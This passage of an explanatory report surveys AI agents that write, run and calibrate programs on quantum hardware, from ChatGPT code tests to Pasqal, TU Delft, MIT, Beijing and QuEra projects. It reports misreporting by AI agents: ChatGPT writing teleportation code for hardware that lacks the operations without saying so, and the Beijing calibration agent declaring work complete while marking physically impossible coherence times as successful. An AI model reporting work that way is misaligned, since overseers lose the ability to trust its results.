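The second class needs local addressing, which means controlling single atoms separately. One form of it is local detuning. In Pasqal's software, the user gives each atom $k$ a weight $\epsilon_k$, and its detuning becomes

$$\delta_k(t)=\delta(t)+\epsilon_k\,\delta_{\text{local}}(t)$$

For example, a user can start a row of four atoms in 1010 by shifting the second and fourth so far from the laser's frequency that a pulse excites only the first and third. Local detuning can also represent optimisation problems in which some points of a graph are worth more than others. But each atom's weight stays fixed and all atoms share the curve $\delta_{\text{local}}(t)$, so local detuning would not be enough for a proposal that needs a separately timed pulse on each atom.

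Quantonation's post presents the excluded papers as a "demand-driven map" for future hardware. The survey identifies the two main gaps, but it is a poor guide to how many more papers each upgrade would let the machines run. One query targeted XY papers and none targeted local addressing, which may partly explain why the XY class is larger. That class also includes proposals that need two species of atom, or interactions modified by microwaves, and an XY mode alone would not be enough to run all of these.

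The counts include only the first rule each paper broke, which adds to the uncertainty. If the agent checked the rules in the order listed, some of the 87 papers that need local addressing also need XY interactions, so local addressing alone would not make them runnable. Some of the 141 XY papers may also need a different readout, because a plain measurement of zeros and ones often does not reveal magnetic order within a plane.

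### The 256-atom experiment

Some limits are already out of date. The survey capped atoms at 100, but Pasqal lists SA1 with up to 200 qubits. It is unclear how many of these a user can use. Pasqal's general specifications allow 200 laser traps, with atoms in at most 45 per cent of them. That would be 90 atoms, but the first agent ran 96 on SA1.

*Exploring the Relaxation Landscape of a 2D Quantum Magnet* (Mendes-Santos, Vovrosh and colleagues, August 2026) describes Pasqal's 256-atom simulation of a magnet. The atoms interacted through the same Ising-type force as those on FC1. The experiment produced XY behaviour only by driving the atoms strongly, without using an XY mode.

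The researchers arranged the atoms in a 16-by-16 square, all in the ground state, then switched on a constant drive and followed the array for about two microseconds. They wanted to know how quickly it would thermalise, meaning that its measurable properties settle to the values expected at a fixed temperature. The speed depended on the ratio $h/J$, where $h$ is half the Rabi frequency and $J$ is a quarter of the interaction between neighbours.

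- At $h/J=2.5$, the correlations between atoms reached their thermal values within a time of about $1/J$.
- At $h/J=6$, they levelled off above the thermal value and stayed there.
- At $h/J=3.5$, they drifted slowly towards the thermal value, which the researchers had not expected and cannot yet fully explain.

The XY behaviour appears at the highest ratio. In the magnetic picture, a strong drive makes each spin rotate rapidly about the x axis, which mixes the z and y directions:

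$$\sigma^z\;\to\;\sigma^z\cos(2ht)+\sigma^y\sin(2ht)$$

The interaction contains the product $\sigma^z_i\sigma^z_j$. Averaged over one rotation, the squared cosine and squared sine each give one half and the mixed terms vanish, which leaves

$$\sigma^z_i\sigma^z_j\;\to\;\tfrac12\left(\sigma^z_i\sigma^z_j+\sigma^y_i\sigma^y_j\right)$$

This is an XY model with the axes renamed. Mendes-Santos and colleagues suggest the method as another way to create XY interactions, so the survey's third rule may exclude some papers that a global laser could already handle. The method would not help with proposals that depend on the longer range of true XY interactions, because the interaction still falls with the sixth power of distance.

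A small version might fit on FC1. At full drive, a ratio of 6 requires a spacing of about 7.7 micrometres, and a 7-by-7 array with that spacing fits within the machine's listed radius. The result would probably be less clean, because FC1 switches its laser more slowly than the 256-atom machine that Pasqal described in March.

Three classical simulation methods agreed with one another on the full array for a time of about $1/J$ and then diverged, so they can't be used to check the later measurements. An exact simulation of 25 atoms showed the same three kinds of behaviour, which is good evidence that the slow regime is real. Exactly how fast correlations decay in that regime is less certain, because noise also changed the decay rate in the 25-atom simulations.

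Outside users do not appear to have access to a machine with 256 atoms. Mendes-Santos and colleagues do not name their machine, but it was probably FM1, at Pasqal's site in Massy, near Paris. Leclerc, Julià-Farré and colleagues had used FM1 with the same Rydberg state a few months earlier, in *One-to-one quantum simulation of a frustrated magnet with 256 qubits* (2026). The four other machines in that study, including FC1, held 100 atoms each. Pasqal's list of machines for users has six with between 100 and 200 qubits, and none with 256.

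*Quantum phases of matter on a 256-atom programmable quantum simulator* (Ebadi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) described an array of this size almost five years before Leclerc and colleagues did. Keesling was a co-author of the 2021 paper.

Opening a 256-atom machine to everyone would raise the share of implementable papers from 49 to at most 52 per cent, since only 17 papers are in the "more than 100 atoms" class. The extra atoms would help more with proposals that already pass the rules. Leclerc and colleagues, who studied one-third order on a triangular lattice as the agent had, found that locating the transition clearly takes roughly 100 atoms or more. The agent's two registers had 49 and 100 atoms.

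Local detuning is due to arrive with Vela, Pasqal's next machine, but the company has given different dates for Vela. Its 2025 roadmap put the machine in 2027. Its outlook for 2026 announced a launch that year, with more than 256 qubits. Its *Quantum Computers* page now lists "200+ qubits", with orders in 2026 and deliveries from 2027. That page does not mention XY interactions, which the largest group of excluded papers needs.

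## Was it the first AI to write and run quantum programs?

No, a language model was already sending its own circuits to real quantum chips by February 2026, and an agent had used Pasqal's machine in Canada by May. The new element in July was that the agent started from a scientific paper or a patent and had to work out the experiment itself.

### ChatGPT's outdated code

A year earlier, the prospects looked much worse. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computers Aren’t Quite Ready For LLM Vibe Coders, Study Finds* covered a June 2025 preprint from Southern Methodist University in Texas, *Programming Quantum Computers with Large Language Models* (Henderson, Henderson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, for two standard programs: one that entangles two qubits, and one that performs teleportation, which transfers the state of one qubit to another. They wanted a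 version of each for IBM's machines, in the programming package Qiskit, and another for the light-based machines of the Canadian company Xanadu. They made each request in five separate chats and gave ChatGPT up to three tries per chat to produce code that ran.

| Target | Entangled state: chats that succeeded | Teleportation: chats that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| IBM simulator | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
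| IBM hardware | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Xanadu simulator | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Xanadu hardware | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The quantum part of the 23 programs for IBM hardware was mostly right, but all of them failed because they used an obsolete method of connecting to the machine. IBM had changed that part of Qiskit several times, and ChatGPT had learned an old version. The error message was too general to reveal the cause, and the researchers gave ChatGPT only its last line. ChatGPT referred the user to Qiskit's documentation, which probably had the answer.

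ChatGPT made more fundamental mistakes on Xanadu's machines. It kept trying to build the entangled state from qubit gates, which those machines don't have. Henderson and colleagues put this down to the smaller number of examples online. Xanadu's hardware also lacks the operations needed for teleportation, but ChatGPT wrote 15 teleportation programs for it without pointing this out. The Pasqal agent did better when the researchers asked it for Z3 order on FC1, although its prompt had told it to report such obstacles.

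Henderson and colleagues wrote that Qiskit 1.0 was only months old, which dates their tests to 2024. The tests were therefore already old when the preprint came out. They tested a chatbot, not an agent, so a person had to run every program. One program ran on real Xanadu hardware after two rounds of error messages.

### An agent that looks things up

A group at the University of Toronto released El Agente Cuántico in December 2025. *EL AGENTE CUÁNTICO* (Gustin, Mantilla Calderón and colleagues, 2026) describes a central agent that hands work to six others, each responsible for one package of quantum software. These agents start with very few instructions and search the web for the package's manual before writing and running Python code, so they depend less on what the model learned in training.

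In one test, the researchers asked for the lowest energy of a hydrogen molecule at a range of distances between its two atoms. They specified a variational method, which adjusts a quantum circuit until its energy stops falling. The agent chose the form of the circuit, ran the calculation and checked the results against the exact energies. The results matched to about a ten-millionth of a hartree, the atomic unit of energy. A correct program should be this accurate, because the circuit covers every way of exciting one or two electrons and the molecule has only two. The test shows that the agent can set up a standard calculation properly.

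Gustin and colleagues avoided a fixed workflow for El Agente Cuántico because they think one makes agents brittle when a question is unusual. Dalyac and colleagues instead used six skills that take every experiment through the same stages. A fixed workflow is easier to justify when a mistake wastes hours on a quantum computer. El Agente Cuántico ran its simulations on ordinary computers, where a failed run wastes little.

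### How a request reaches the machine

One way for an agent to send jobs to a quantum computer is through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. A program called an MCP server gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one needs. The model replies with a structured request, and the server carries it out.

Shiraishi, Hamamura and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Context Protocol Server for Quantum Execution in Hybrid Quantum-HPC Environments*, built such a server for the Japanese supercomputer ABCI-Q. Their main example is a request to prepare a three-qubit GHZ state and measure it 2,000 times. A GHZ state is an equal superposition of 000 and 111. The model first has to write a circuit that produces it:

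- An H gate on the first qubit turns 000 into an equal superposition of 000 and 100.
- A CNOT gate from the first qubit to the second turns 100 into 110.
- A CNOT gate from the second qubit to the third turns 110 into 111. Neither CNOT changes 000.

The model then puts the circuit into a request for one of the tools on its list. In simplified form, the request looks like this:

```json
{
  "action": "call_tool",
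  "tool": "sampler_qasm_cudaq",
  "arguments": {
    "circuit": "h q[0]; cx q[0],q[1]; cx q[1],q[2]; measure q -> c;",
    "shots": 2000
  }
}
```

The server turns this request into a job for the supercomputer, waits for it to finish and returns the counts. In one run, 000 appeared 996 times and 111 appeared 1,004 times. An average run took about two minutes, of which the simulation took half a second. Most of the rest was spent waiting for the job to start.

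This arrangement would have helped ChatGPT because the code that connects to the machine sits in the server, where a person can update it, and the model never has to write it. The model still has to format the request correctly. The GHZ task succeeded in six of eight runs, and the other two failed because of formatting errors, although their circuits were correct.

Shiraishi and colleagues also sent the GHZ circuit to H2-1E, which returned 42 counts of 000, 57 of 111 and one stray 110. H2-1E is an emulator of a Quantinuum machine, so this experiment did not use a real quantum computer either. Dalyac and colleagues call this system the closest to their own and describe it as giving an agent access to a QPU. It was designed to do that, but the published tests used only emulators.

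### Claude on two real chips

By the time Shiraishi and colleagues published their work in April 2026, the project behind the *Quantum VibeCoding* website, at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, had already used MCP to reach real hardware. According to TU Delft's *Can AI support quantum computing work?*, one person with no quantum programming experience carried out the project with Claude Code.

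TU Delft's *An AI Ran Its Own Quantum Experiment on Real Hardware* reports that on 10 February 2026 Claude sent three circuits to an emulator, six to Tuna-9, a nine-qubit chip in Delft, and eight to IBM's 133-qubit Torino. TU Delft presents this as the first time an agent designed and ran an experiment across several platforms with direct access to the hardware. Those qualifiers matter because agents had already run calibration experiments on a quantum processor in *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, by Cao, Zhang and colleagues.

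Claude first prepared a Bell state, the equal superposition of 00 and 11, and measured how close each chip came to it. The fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect match, follows from three averages:

$$F=\frac{1+\langle ZZ\rangle+\langle XX\rangle-\langle YY\rangle}{4}$$

Each average shows how often the two qubits agree when measured along the same axis, from +1 for always to −1 for never. A perfect Bell state gives +1, +1 and −1. Tuna-9 gave 0.745, 0.756 and −0.734, so its fidelity was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for Torino.

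Claude then proposed measuring how quickly the state deteriorates in longer circuits. It added pairs of CNOT gates, which would cancel each other out on a perfect machine. IBM's software deleted the pairs as redundant, so the circuits all ended up the same length. Claude noticed this, inserted barriers to prevent the deletion and ran the circuits again.

The follow-up also contains a mistake that the project did not catch. TU Delft reports that Tuna-9's fidelity fell from 0.87 with one CNOT to 0.62 with fifteen, but the first test had put the one-CNOT fidelity at 0.81. The new figures are only the share of shots that gave 00 or 11, which for fifteen gates was 52.8 plus 9.1 per cent. Two unentangled qubits that had both decayed to 0 would score a perfect 1 on this measure. Given those two percentages, the real fidelity with fifteen gates can't have been higher than 0.53. The Pasqal agent's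 mean magnetisation had the same weakness.

The project found many other errors. TU Delft's *Methodology* lists 445 sessions with Claude Code and quotes many of the person's prompts, including a request to explain what a Hamiltonian is. When the person asked Claude to act as a sceptical reviewer, it found that the project's own code for the CNOT gate was broken, which had made every calculated Bell state wrong. Another bug resembled the one in Pasqal's graph-colouring test. The analysis code always read the last two bits of each string, which was right for qubits 0 and 1 but wrong for other pairs. The person became suspicious because qubits 4 and 6 appeared to give random data. Someone without specialist training can catch an error that makes the data look like nonsense, but the inflated fidelities looked reasonable and remained uncorrected.

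The Delft project also started from published papers before Pasqal did. Claude chose six experiments that seemed small enough to repeat and tested 27 of their claims. TU Delft's *How might AI accelerate quantum?* reports that 93 per cent passed, or 25 of the 27. The project chose the claims and judged the results itself, and it had to shrink some of the experiments, including one that went from 127 qubits to nine.

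### Books on Pasqal's machine

The Pasqal agent's most direct predecessor was QOuLiPo, Jurczak's literary project on FC1. Quantonation's post says he triggered every job from a chat window with Claude and did not need an MCP server.

Jurczak turned each book into a graph. He divided the book into passages, used a language model to represent the meaning of each passage as a list of 1,024 numbers, and linked the passages whose lists were most alike. He wanted to find the largest set of passages with no links between them, which he calls the book's backbone. This is the graph's largest independent set, so the blockade can help find it, as in the colouring test. He also had Claude write 29 texts to match graphs chosen in advance, many of them designed to suit the machine.

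For 19 of these graphs, Jurczak compared the best shot, usually out of 1,000, with the exact answer from an ordinary computer. The best valid set was 84 to 100 per cent of the maximum size. Taking the best of 1,000 shots is a generous test. On a 25-atom grid, for example, only 2.4 per cent of the shots produced a set of the maximum size.

For real books, the machine often solved a different problem from the one Jurczak had posed. The links between passages of Galileo's *Dialogo* do not fit on a flat surface, so the arrangement of atoms preserved only about half of them. The machine found a set 97 per cent of the maximum size for the graph it was given, but that set recovered only 14 of the 23 passages in the book's actual backbone. An ordinary computer found the full backbone in well under a second, and Jurczak claims no speedup.

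The exact answer gave him a reliable way to check the agent's work. A program can test whether a set contains linked passages and compare its size with the known maximum, without any judgement about physics.

### Products for sale, and a model that only writes

Several companies sell similar tools. Conductor Quantum says in *Introducing Coda MCP* that its server lets any compatible agent run circuits on machines from IBM, AQT, IQM, IonQ and Rigetti. In an April 2026 press release, which Ur Rehman posted as *Classiq Introduces AI Agent for Quantum Software Development*, Classiq claims that its agent is "expert-level" and turns plain-language goals into programs ready for real hardware. Neither announcement includes test results. Sandle (2026) reported in *Can teams of AI agents make quantum research more reliable?* that a newer product, Haiqu's AgenticOS, coordinates several specialised agents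 and leaves validation and experimental decisions to human researchers.

Zhang reports that Nouhaila Innan, a physicist at New York University Abu Dhabi, and her colleagues adapted LLaMA, an open model from Meta, to write quantum code. The adapted model can't yet run the code, but it has reportedly cut some four-day jobs to one day. Zhang does not say which jobs these were or how the group measured the time.

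The model is probably the one in *PennyCoder* (Basit, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which Innan co-authored. The paper does not contain the four-day figure. The group trained a small version of LLaMA on 3,347 examples of code for PennyLane, Xanadu's general package for quantum programming. To save computing power, they left the original model unchanged and trained a small correction to some of its weight matrices:

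$$W'=W+AB$$

Here $W$ is an original matrix, and $A$ and $B$ are two thin ones. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The finished model is small enough for a laboratory to run on its own computers, so it does not have to send unpublished work to an outside company.

PennyCoder solved 117 of 264 programming tasks, while the unadapted model solved 89. PennyCoder solved none of the three tasks on compilation, noise and hardware. An example in the paper shows why running the code would not be enough to check it. Basit and colleagues asked for a program that learns whether to move left or right. PennyCoder's program produces a decision, but the decision can't depend on the current position because the circuit never receives it.

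### What the Pasqal agent added

| System | Source of the task | Kind of machine | Real quantum hardware? | Who checked the physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, tested in 2024 | Two textbook programs | Gate-based and light-based | One program ran; all IBM runs failed | The researchers |
| PennyCoder, July 2025 | Written programming tasks | None; it only writes code | No | The researchers |
| El Agente Cuántico, December 2025 | Plain-language requests | Ordinary computers | No | The researchers, partly against exact results |
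| Delft project, February 2026 | Requests and published experiments | Gate-based, superconducting | Yes | One person without quantum programming experience, with Claude |
| ABCI-Q server, April 2026 | Fully specified requests | Simulator and ion-trap emulator | No | The researchers, against known results |
| QOuLiPo, May 2026 | Graphs made from books | Analog, neutral atoms | Yes | Jurczak, against exact solutions |
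| Pasqal agent, July 2026 | Two papers and a patent application | Analog, neutral atoms | Yes | Physicists, mostly from Pasqal |

Dalyac and colleagues do not claim to have built the first agent to run a quantum program. They argue that earlier systems for operating quantum hardware "assume a well-defined target". That description fits the GHZ example, where the printed prompt specified the state, the number of shots and even the tool. It fits the Delft project less well, because Claude had already extracted claims from papers in that project and tested them on real chips. Their survey of earlier work does not mention the Delft project.

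The Delft papers, however, described experiments that someone had already done. Among the systems in the table, only the Pasqal agent took proposals from a purely theoretical paper and a patent application and ran them on real hardware. It also had to decide whether each proposal would fit the machine. Dalyac and colleagues point out that another system, AI-Mandel, goes further in one respect by choosing its own research questions in quantum optics and designing experiments to answer them.

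Starting from a theory paper also makes the agent's work harder to check. Anyone who asks for a GHZ state knows that half the shots should give 000 and the other half 111. The triangular-lattice experiment had no such obvious answer, so a poor choice of observable was easy to miss.

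## Can AI agents also calibrate and repair quantum hardware?

The Pasqal agent can run a short calibration before it submits a job, but Pasqal's engineers maintain the machine, including its lasers, and decide which settings an outside user may change. An agent in the laboratory does part of the engineers' work. It controls the signal generators or lasers directly and has to find settings that nobody has measured yet. Its mistakes can do more harm than a bad program sent through the cloud, which wastes some machine time, because a bad setting can stop the machine for every user.

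Agents can already do much of this work when the signals are clear and someone has written down the procedure. Most of the evidence comes from superconducting chips. *Case Study* (Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that these chips suit agents because researchers control the experiment almost entirely through software once a chip is packaged and cold.

### Calibrating one superconducting qubit

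A superconducting qubit is a small electrical circuit that works close to absolute zero. Its energy levels are unevenly spaced, so microwaves of the right frequency can move it between the two lowest levels, 0 and 1, without pushing it higher. Researchers read the qubit by sending a signal to a resonator, a neighboring circuit whose frequency shifts slightly with the qubit's state.

Qubits built to the same design still differ, and their properties drift, so each one needs its own calibration. The figures below are from the first qubit that an agent calibrated for Yankelevich and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

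1. Find the resonator. The experimenter sweeps the frequency of a weak signal and looks for a dip in what comes back. Here it was at 7.2928 GHz. Too strong a signal also excites the qubit and moves the dip, so the experimenter tests several powers.
2. Find the qubit's frequency. One pulse goes to the qubit and another reads the resonator. The resonator's response changes when the first pulse matches the qubit's frequency, which was 3.803 GHz.
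3. Set the pulse that flips the qubit. As the pulse gets stronger, the probability of measuring 1 rises and falls as $\sin^2(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is proportional to the pulse's strength. At $\theta=\pi$ the pulse turns 0 into 1. A pulse that is 5 per cent too strong fails about 0.6 per cent of the time.
4. Measure how long the qubit stays in 1. The experimenter flips it, waits for a time $t$ and reads it. The probability of still finding 1 falls as $e^{-t/T_1}$, and $T_1$ was 32 microseconds.
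5. Measure how long a superposition lasts. A half-strength pulse creates an equal superposition, and a second one follows after a wait. This is a Ramsey measurement, and it gives

$$P_1=\tfrac12\left(1+e^{-t/T_2}\cos 2\pi\Delta t\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the error in the pulse's frequency. An error of 0.1 MHz produces one oscillation every 10 microseconds, so the measurement also corrects the frequency from the second step. $T_2$ was 59 microseconds, and the result can be checked against $T_1$ because $T_2$ can never exceed twice $T_1$.

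A mistake at one step spoils the later ones. For example, a strong pulse can lift the qubit from 0 to the level above 1 by supplying two microwave photons at once. This produces a second signal, at 3.727 GHz on the MIT qubit, close to the qubit's frequency. An agent that confuses the two will calibrate the wrong transition.

### Written procedures in Oxford, generated code in Chicago

Cao and colleagues, at Oxford and Toronto, gave their agents written procedures like those a laboratory prepares for new doctoral students. One agent divides a procedure into stages, each with an instruction and a plain-language rule for choosing the next stage. Other agents turn the instructions into code and inspect the resulting plots. The researchers tested the system on three neighbouring qubits of a 16-qubit chip.

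The researchers first deliberately moved one qubit's settings away from their best values. The agents ran a Ramsey measurement, but it covered too few oscillations to give a frequency, so they repeated it over a longer time. They then corrected the pulse and tested it with random sequences of gates.

Next, the agents looked for a gate that entangles two qubits by driving both at one frequency. Only some combinations of frequency and strength work. The agents found a good one in three hours, within a limit of 100 experiments, and the language model cost less than $5. The researchers had supplied the rules for the search. After a success, the agents were to increase the strength or move closer to a qubit's own frequency, and after a failure they were to back off. Finally, the agents prepared a three-qubit GHZ state from a plain-language request and measured its quality.

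The University of Oxford's *Developing AI agents for self-driving quantum laboratories* describes this performance as on par with that of expert researchers. Cao and colleagues judge the model's speed to be roughly comparable to a person's. It took a few seconds to inspect each plot, longer than a person would, but it wrote code faster. A person who saw something going wrong could only stop the whole program, not step in partway.

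These agents could call only the experiments that people had already coded. *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes HAL, a University of Chicago system that instead uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write new code for each step. One component plans the step and decides what short report the code should return, such as "Found 4 resonators", and another writes the code. The model therefore receives a short message instead of thousands of raw numbers, which language models handle poorly.

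In one test, a researcher asked HAL to find eight resonators but deliberately gave it a frequency range that contained only four. HAL reported four, then found all eight after the researcher told it to widen the range. The test doesn't show whether HAL would have noticed the shortfall by itself.

The other test resembles Pasqal's work and came four months earlier. In it, HAL repeated an experiment that other physicists had already done. A chatbot extracted the procedure from a published paper, and HAL adapted it to the laboratory's equipment and ran it. The procedure measures leakage, which happens when reading a qubit knocks it into a state that is neither 0 nor 1. Pulses then no longer flip the qubit, so the correlation between the flips sent and the flips observed decays as $(1-L)^j$ over $j$ readings. HAL's fit gave a leakage rate $L$ of 0.124 ± 0.017, at which the correlation roughly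 halves after five readings.

HAL collects data in one step and analyses it in another. Li and colleagues argue that this separation guards against invented results, because the code that collects the data is written without knowledge of the analysis, and made-up data would probably cause an obvious failure. Their argument is reasonable, but the separation would not catch real data with the wrong labels, as in Pasqal's graph-colouring test.

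### A 112-qubit chip in 4.7 hours

Xu, Han and colleagues (*Vibe Calibration*, 2026) ran a much larger test in Beijing. They developed their agent's skills on a one-qubit device under full supervision, improved them on a 16-qubit device with an expert on call, and then used them on a 112-qubit chip. The agent runs in Claude Code, as Pasqal's does, but it uses a version of the open model Qwen that the group trained on records of earlier calibrations.

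Each skill has a numerical pass mark. One of these is used to detect the two-photon signal described above. Doubling the pulse's strength makes the qubit oscillate twice as fast if the agent has found the right transition, but four times as fast if it has found the two-photon one. If the ratio is far from 2, the agent searches for the frequency again.

Xu and colleagues report that the agent calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits in 4.7 hours, compared with an estimated 18 to 24 hours for an expert. They also timed an expert on 16 of the qubits. The expert took 3.8 hours and the agent took 0.6. Their results agreed on 14 qubits. On the other two, the expert and the agent chose different readout strengths, and the agent's choice was marginally better.

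The group describes the large run as free of human intervention, but the 4.7 hours include time for reconnecting cables by hand. The transcript of the agent's work in an appendix starts after ordinary scripts had already set the magnetic flux that tunes each qubit, a stage Xu and colleagues call time-consuming. If the expert's estimate includes this stage and the 4.7 hours do not, the real speedup is smaller. The operator also told the agent to run the existing scripts and not write its own.

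The results in the transcript differ from those in the main text:

| | Expert | Agent, main text | Agent, transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits with a valid $T_1$ | 112 of 112 | 108 of 112 | 103 of 108 |
| Qubits with a valid $T_2$ | 110 of 112 | 102 of 112 | 83 of 108 |
| Median $T_1$ | 95.7 µs | 96.2 µs | about 70 µs |
| Median $T_2$ | 14.4 µs | 7.9 µs | 19 to 3,433 µs |

In the transcript, the Ramsey measurement failed on all 25 qubits of one group. The agent suspected its own settings and tried to rerun the measurement, but it could not copy the new script to the laboratory computer. It then declared the work complete but listed the failures. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the readout or other hardware, which the skill did not cover.

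The measurements that passed are also questionable. The transcript gives a range of median $T_2$ values for the other groups, with an upper end of 3,433 microseconds. That is impossible for qubits with a $T_1$ of about 70 microseconds, because $T_2$ can be at most twice $T_1$, or about 140. The cause may be bad fits or a unit error. The agent marked all 83 measurements as successful, though comparing $T_2$ with $T_1$ would have exposed the problem.

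The agent's $T_2$ in the main text is lower for a simpler reason. The expert tuned each qubit to the flux at which its frequency is least sensitive to noise, while the agent stopped near that point. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of operating point, not to a fault in the chip. They are right that the chip is not at fault, but finding the least sensitive point is part of calibration, and the expert did it better.

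Success also depended on the model's training. The version used in the main run had learned from 120 examples of operator-approved actions. Given unfamiliar instructions for another chip, it followed them fully in five of six sessions. A version trained on 8,796 short pieces of calibration knowledge did not follow them fully in any of its five sessions, and sometimes went back to the old procedure.

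### Clear and faint signals at MIT

Yankelevich and colleagues gave their agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a chip that nobody had measured before. The chip had six qubits that were not connected to one another, four with fixed frequencies and two with tunable ones. MIT researchers ran the experiments. OpenAI published the study, and two of its authors work there. Those two advised on the agent's setup and commented on the text.

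The agent found all six resonators. It then made 40 target measurements on the four fixed-frequency qubits, 36 of them (90 per cent) without researchers stepping in to improve them. This is a strong result for a new chip, but it excludes the tunable qubits, where the agent had more trouble.

The frequency of a tunable qubit changes with an applied current, so the agent had to trace a curve instead of finding a single value. The signal was faint over much of the range. After several scans that showed only noise, the agent found the top of the curve, tried to improve the scan, and gave up because the fit was poor. A researcher told it to scan a wider range and suggested settings. The agent wrongly judged its next fine scan acceptable, although the curve had probably left the scanned area at the edges. After the researcher pointed this out, the agent found the missing parts and produced a scan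 that the researcher accepted.

Even the accepted scan has an unexplained crossing near 4.8 GHz and an unexplained asymmetry. Someone has to judge whether such features matter for the planned experiment. Yankelevich and colleagues think agents are likely to be weak at this, because published papers mostly contain the final successful measurements and few of the failures from which experimenters learn what to ignore.

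The agents at MIT were also slower than experienced researchers, according to the group's informal impression, while the one in Beijing was several times faster. This is probably because the Beijing agent had less to decide. It ran finished scripts with fixed pass marks on groups of 28 qubits, whereas the MIT agents chose their own measurement settings on a new chip and sometimes spent time on the wrong explanation for a failure. Adding more agents would not speed up the work much, because the measurements have to run one after another.

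The MIT group saves time mainly because the agents can work at night or while the researchers do something else. An expert needs about a day for a set of fixed-frequency qubits and a week for tunable ones, and the group makes many such chips. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 Sol helps run quantum computing experiments* (2026) reports that the agents now do this routine work regularly, but Yankelevich gives them narrower goals in new kinds of experiments.

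### A laser program written by Claude

QuEra, a company in Boston, builds neutral-atom machines like Pasqal's, so its work is the closest to the equipment the Pasqal agent uses. Its lasers must stay at exact frequencies, and a feedback system called a lock keeps them there. A strong disturbance can make a laser jump to another stable frequency. The lock then appears to be working, but the laser no longer controls the atoms properly. To recover it, an expert sweeps a coarse control until the laser returns to the right region, eases off, and checks the wavelength against an absolute reference.

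QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude learned to do this on a testbed with about $700,000 of equipment. Claude controlled the equipment through the Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic developed with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus. The standard gives every device a driver with simple commands for reading and changing settings, and safety limits that the agent cannot override. Claude tried a recovery, read the instruments and revised its method, often overnight. QuEra's engineers reviewed each step, and their laser specialist stopped Claude more than once from pursuing an idea that seemed right but was wrong.

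The result is an ordinary program that runs without Claude. QuEra tested it 100 times on each of seven kinds of fault, without giving it the fault type. It recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials. Most recoveries took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds and the hardest took 10 to 14, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. QuEra attributes the five misses to a single problem with the test equipment. The program never reported success on the wrong frequency in the 700 trials, so the true rate of that error for similar faults is probably below about 0.4 per cent. It also recovered from all 43 spontaneous jumps during the pilot.

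QuEra (2026) adds in its press release that four specialists had earlier spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script by hand. QuEra does not report in either account how that script would have done on the same 700 trials, so it is unclear how much better Claude's program is than one written by people. In the press release, QuEra also describes the laser system as "in a QuEra quantum computer", although the tests took place on the testbed and the live machines come next. QuEra's current cloud machine, Aquila, is already available more than 99 per cent of the time, so faster recovery could raise its availability by less than one percentage point. QuEra expects a larger benefit on future machines that run one program for hours or days, where a lost lock could ruin the whole run.

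Claude also tuned the lock, a task it still does live. It adjusted 12 settings and measured the noise after every change, about 12,500 times in all. The remaining noise fell to a fifth of its previous level. The lock had been dropping 1.6 times an hour, but with the new settings it did not drop once in a 19-hour test. A separate instrument showed that Claude's settings matched a specialist's across most of the spectrum and removed a disturbance near 220 kHz that the specialist had missed. This is good evidence that the settings work, but the job may not need a language model. Ordinary optimisation software can also search 12 settings for the lowest noise, and QuEra does not report trying it.

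### Acting live or writing a program

A program works well for faults that recur and have a clear test of success. It reacts faster than a language model can, and engineers can read it before they use it. It also follows the same rules every time, so 700 trials are a fair guide to how it will handle similar faults later. However, it may have no suitable response to a fault that never came up during development. A live agent can try something new, but it may misjudge the outcome, as the MIT agent did with the faint curve.

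The MIT group combined an agent with an ordinary loop. The agent calibrated the tunable qubit at one setting, then used the results to start the loop, which took 200 measurements over 12 hours. The loop skipped points where a measurement failed, and the agent investigated a few of them afterwards.

| Case | What chose the next step | Where people helped |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Live agents | Written procedures and search rules |
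| Li and colleagues | Live agent | Laboratory documents and a wider frequency range |
| Xu and colleagues | Live agent with fixed pass marks | Skills, cables and, beforehand, scripts for the flux |
| Yankelevich and colleagues | Live agent, then an ordinary loop | Four of 40 measurements and the tunable qubit |
| QuEra, laser recovery | Ordinary program | Review and corrections during development |
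| QuEra, laser tuning | Live agent within safety limits | Goals, limits and the standard of proof |

All of these projects needed expert preparation. The MIT researchers spent several months working out what information their agent needed, including the common physical reasons each measurement fails. *HERA* (2026), which describes an agent for measuring quantum devices made of atomically thin materials, concludes that a model needs details of the laboratory's own equipment and procedures in addition to its general knowledge. According to *QMClaw* (2026), existing methods transfer poorly between hardware setups, suffer from delays and read calibration results unreliably.

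Safety limits can keep some of an agent's mistakes from causing harm. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) mentions agents that write calibration code for trapped-ion machines, where a separate check compares each hardware operation with set limits. Such limits prevent dangerous settings, but they don't help an agent find out why a measurement failed. In a biology example from Anthropic, foam in protein samples caused errors, and researchers at Genentech had to steer Claude away from treating them as software bugs.

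## How reliable are such agents across many tasks?

The Pasqal experiments can't show how reliable such agents are across many tasks. Dalyac and colleagues chose the three tasks, guided the agent through them and judged the results, and they do not report repeating any of the tasks. The agent completed only the first without a scientific mistake that an expert had to correct. Even if the three had been a random sample of such work, one clean success in three would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent. Dalyac and colleagues write that people should judge such agents "not merely on execution success, but on physical accuracy", which requires many more tasks and a grader other than the agent's developers.

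*Evaluating Verified Autonomy in Quantum Engineering* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to this with QIQCBench, a set of 49 quantum engineering tasks. (This is a different Guo from the one who wrote the triangular-lattice paper.) Of the 17 AI systems tested, the best passed 78 per cent of its trials and the worst 3 per cent. Systems that solved a task once often failed when they tried it again.

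### A virtual laboratory with hidden settings

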